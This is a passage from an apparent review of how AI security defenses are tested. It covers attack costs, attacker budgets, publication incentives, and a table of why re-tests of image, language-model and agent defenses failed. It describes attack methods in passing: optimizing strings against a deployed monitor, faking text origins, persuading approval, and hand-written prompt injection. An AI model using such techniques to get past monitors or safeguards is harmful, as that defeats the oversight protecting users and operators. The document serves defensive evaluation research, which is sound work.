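Some designers keep testing after a promising result, as Rusu and colleagues did with their keyed defense. Long tests do not always break a defense. For example, the program-code check in the secret-keeping study held throughout.

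### The cost of a strong attack

Strong tests can take a lot of computing power and labor. Abad and colleagues needed more than 170 days of computing time for 2,798 successful experiments on backdoor defenses, or about an hour and a half each. Their whole study used up the yearly allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. It ran published attacks with fixed settings, so these figures don't include the work of designing an attack for a particular defense.

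Nasr and colleagues describe automated attacks on language models as slow, expensive and hard to tune. One published method requires the user to balance three loss terms and choose a batch size, a step size and a schedule for adding noise. Human testers are often better, but large groups of them are expensive too.

The attacker's budget strongly affects the result. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries but only 66% at the full budget. Kurakin and colleagues also found it hard to compare their attacker with earlier ones. Few of those came with code that others could run, so a designer who wants to use a published attack may have to rebuild it first.

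Narisetty and colleagues are unusually open about running a weaker attack than the one they describe. Their protocol for testing agent defenses calls for an attacker who knows the rules and uses four methods: optimizing strings against the deployed monitor, faking the origin of a text, persuading the user or model to approve an action, and probing fixed rules for leaks. Their first test used a single hand-written injection, and they write that the outcome under a strong, optimized attack is unknown.

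A lack of resources explains much less about why the tests of image defenses fell short. The 2020 team's attacks were consistently simpler than the ones the designers had used, although a few, such as the one on k-Winners-Take-All, took a lot of computation. Some of this work now takes little effort because coding agents can do it.

### Publication incentives

The remaining explanation is researchers' incentives to run strong tests. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, argues that the field holds defenses to a higher standard than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favorable conditions. A defense paper must show that its defense holds across many models, datasets and attackers without making the system much slower or less accurate, and one successful attack refutes that claim.

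Zhang classified the works cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defenses. Security venues published 189 of the attack papers and 90 of the defense papers, while AI venues published 332 and 297. Four large AI conferences had more defense papers than attack papers, but computer-vision conferences had far more attack papers.

The overall ratio depends heavily on which reviews are included. It is 1.40 if works cited in several reviews count each time. Leaving out a single review of black-box attacks lowers it to 1.10, and leaving out one of certified defenses raises it to 1.92. More importantly, counts of cited papers do not show how many papers of each kind reviewers rejected, or why. Zhang acknowledges that citations reflect how people who write literature reviews see the field. An imbalance might also be reasonable while researchers are still discovering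 the main threats, though Zhang finds this objection less convincing for well-studied problems such as adversarial examples. Or the main obstacle might be putting existing defenses into use.

A higher standard could make designers test more thoroughly, because reviewers demand strong evidence. It could also discourage them from looking hard for a successful attack, because one could make their defense unpublishable. The backdoor audit slightly supports the first effect. Security conferences, where attack papers outnumber defense papers two to one, also had the higher share of defenses that considered an adaptive attacker. However, the two studies cover different papers, and the difference between the venues comes from about six papers.

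As for the second effect, nobody has shown that a designer avoided a strong attack for fear of rejection, and some designers of keyed defenses published unflattering results about their own work.

The re-tests show that reviewers at leading conferences accepted many defenses on weak evidence. A reviewer can easily see whether a paper has a section on adaptive attacks, but judging whether those attacks were strong may require running stronger ones.

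Outsiders also have little reason to try to break a single defense, because doing so earns little credit, although attack papers may be easier to publish in general, as Zhang argues. A weak test may therefore go unchallenged until somebody attacks enough defenses to fill a paper. Abad and colleagues also blame pressure to publish quickly, though their audit did not measure it.

### What each test lacked

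The table sorts the original tests by their main shortcoming. A test lacked knowledge if the attack ignored part of the defense. It lacked a working optimizer if the attack accounted for the defense but bad gradients or an unwieldy loss kept the search from making progress. It lacked effort if it needed a stronger attack, more computation or a goal suited to the new defense. Some tests had more than one shortcoming, so a few placements are debatable.

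The table includes 18 image defenses from the 2018 and 2020 re-tests. In the original tests, the main problem was that the attacker didn't know enough about the defense in four cases, lacked a working optimizer in eight, and made too little effort in six. Telling the designers to assume an informed attacker would therefore have fixed only a minority of the tests.

| Missing | Defense | Year of re-test | What the original test did |
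|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Feinman and colleagues' detectors | 2017 | Used four known attacks, the same ones as in training |
| Knowledge | Guo and colleagues' transformations | 2018 | Attacked the network without the transformation |
| Knowledge | PixelDefend | 2018 | Left the cleaning step out of the attack |
| Knowledge | Sparse Fourier transform | 2020 | Made adversarial examples for an unprotected network |
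| Knowledge | Mixup Inference | 2020 | Averaged the results of attacks that ignored the blending |
| Knowledge | Most of the twelve language-model defenses | 2025 | Replayed fixed texts or ran general-purpose attacks |
| Working optimizer | Thermometer encoding | 2018 | Searched among codes that gave poor gradients |
| Working optimizer | Defense-GAN | 2018 | Followed gradients through a long cleaning loop |
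| Working optimizer | Ma and colleagues' detector | 2018 | Penalized distances to neighbors that could change |
| Working optimizer | k-Winners-Take-All | 2020 | Followed gradients that missed the jumps |
| Working optimizer | Rethinking softmax cross-entropy | 2020 | Used a loss whose gradient vanished |
| Working optimizer | Error-correcting codes | 2020 | Computed gradients through numerically unstable steps |
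| Working optimizer | Generative classifiers | 2020 | Attacked three networks and four score terms at once |
| Working optimizer | Turning a Weakness into a Strength | 2020 | Combined four loss terms and left out the sign step |
| Effort | Grosse and Gong networks | 2017 | Aimed weak attacks at the defended system |
| Effort | Random resizing and padding | 2018 | Attacked at most 21 of 12,528 patterns |
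| Effort | Stochastic activation pruning | 2018 | Took one gradient step |
| Effort | The Odds are Odd | 2020 | Borrowed an attack and kept its old goal |
| Effort | Asymmetrical adversarial training | 2020 | Used a loss that could prefer failed attacks |
| Effort | Ensemble diversity | 2020 | Ran the main attacks for only ten steps |
| Effort | ME-Net | 2020 | Used one random draw for each gradient |
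| Effort | Progent, as tested by Narisetty and colleagues | None with a strong, informed attack | Tried one hand-written injection |
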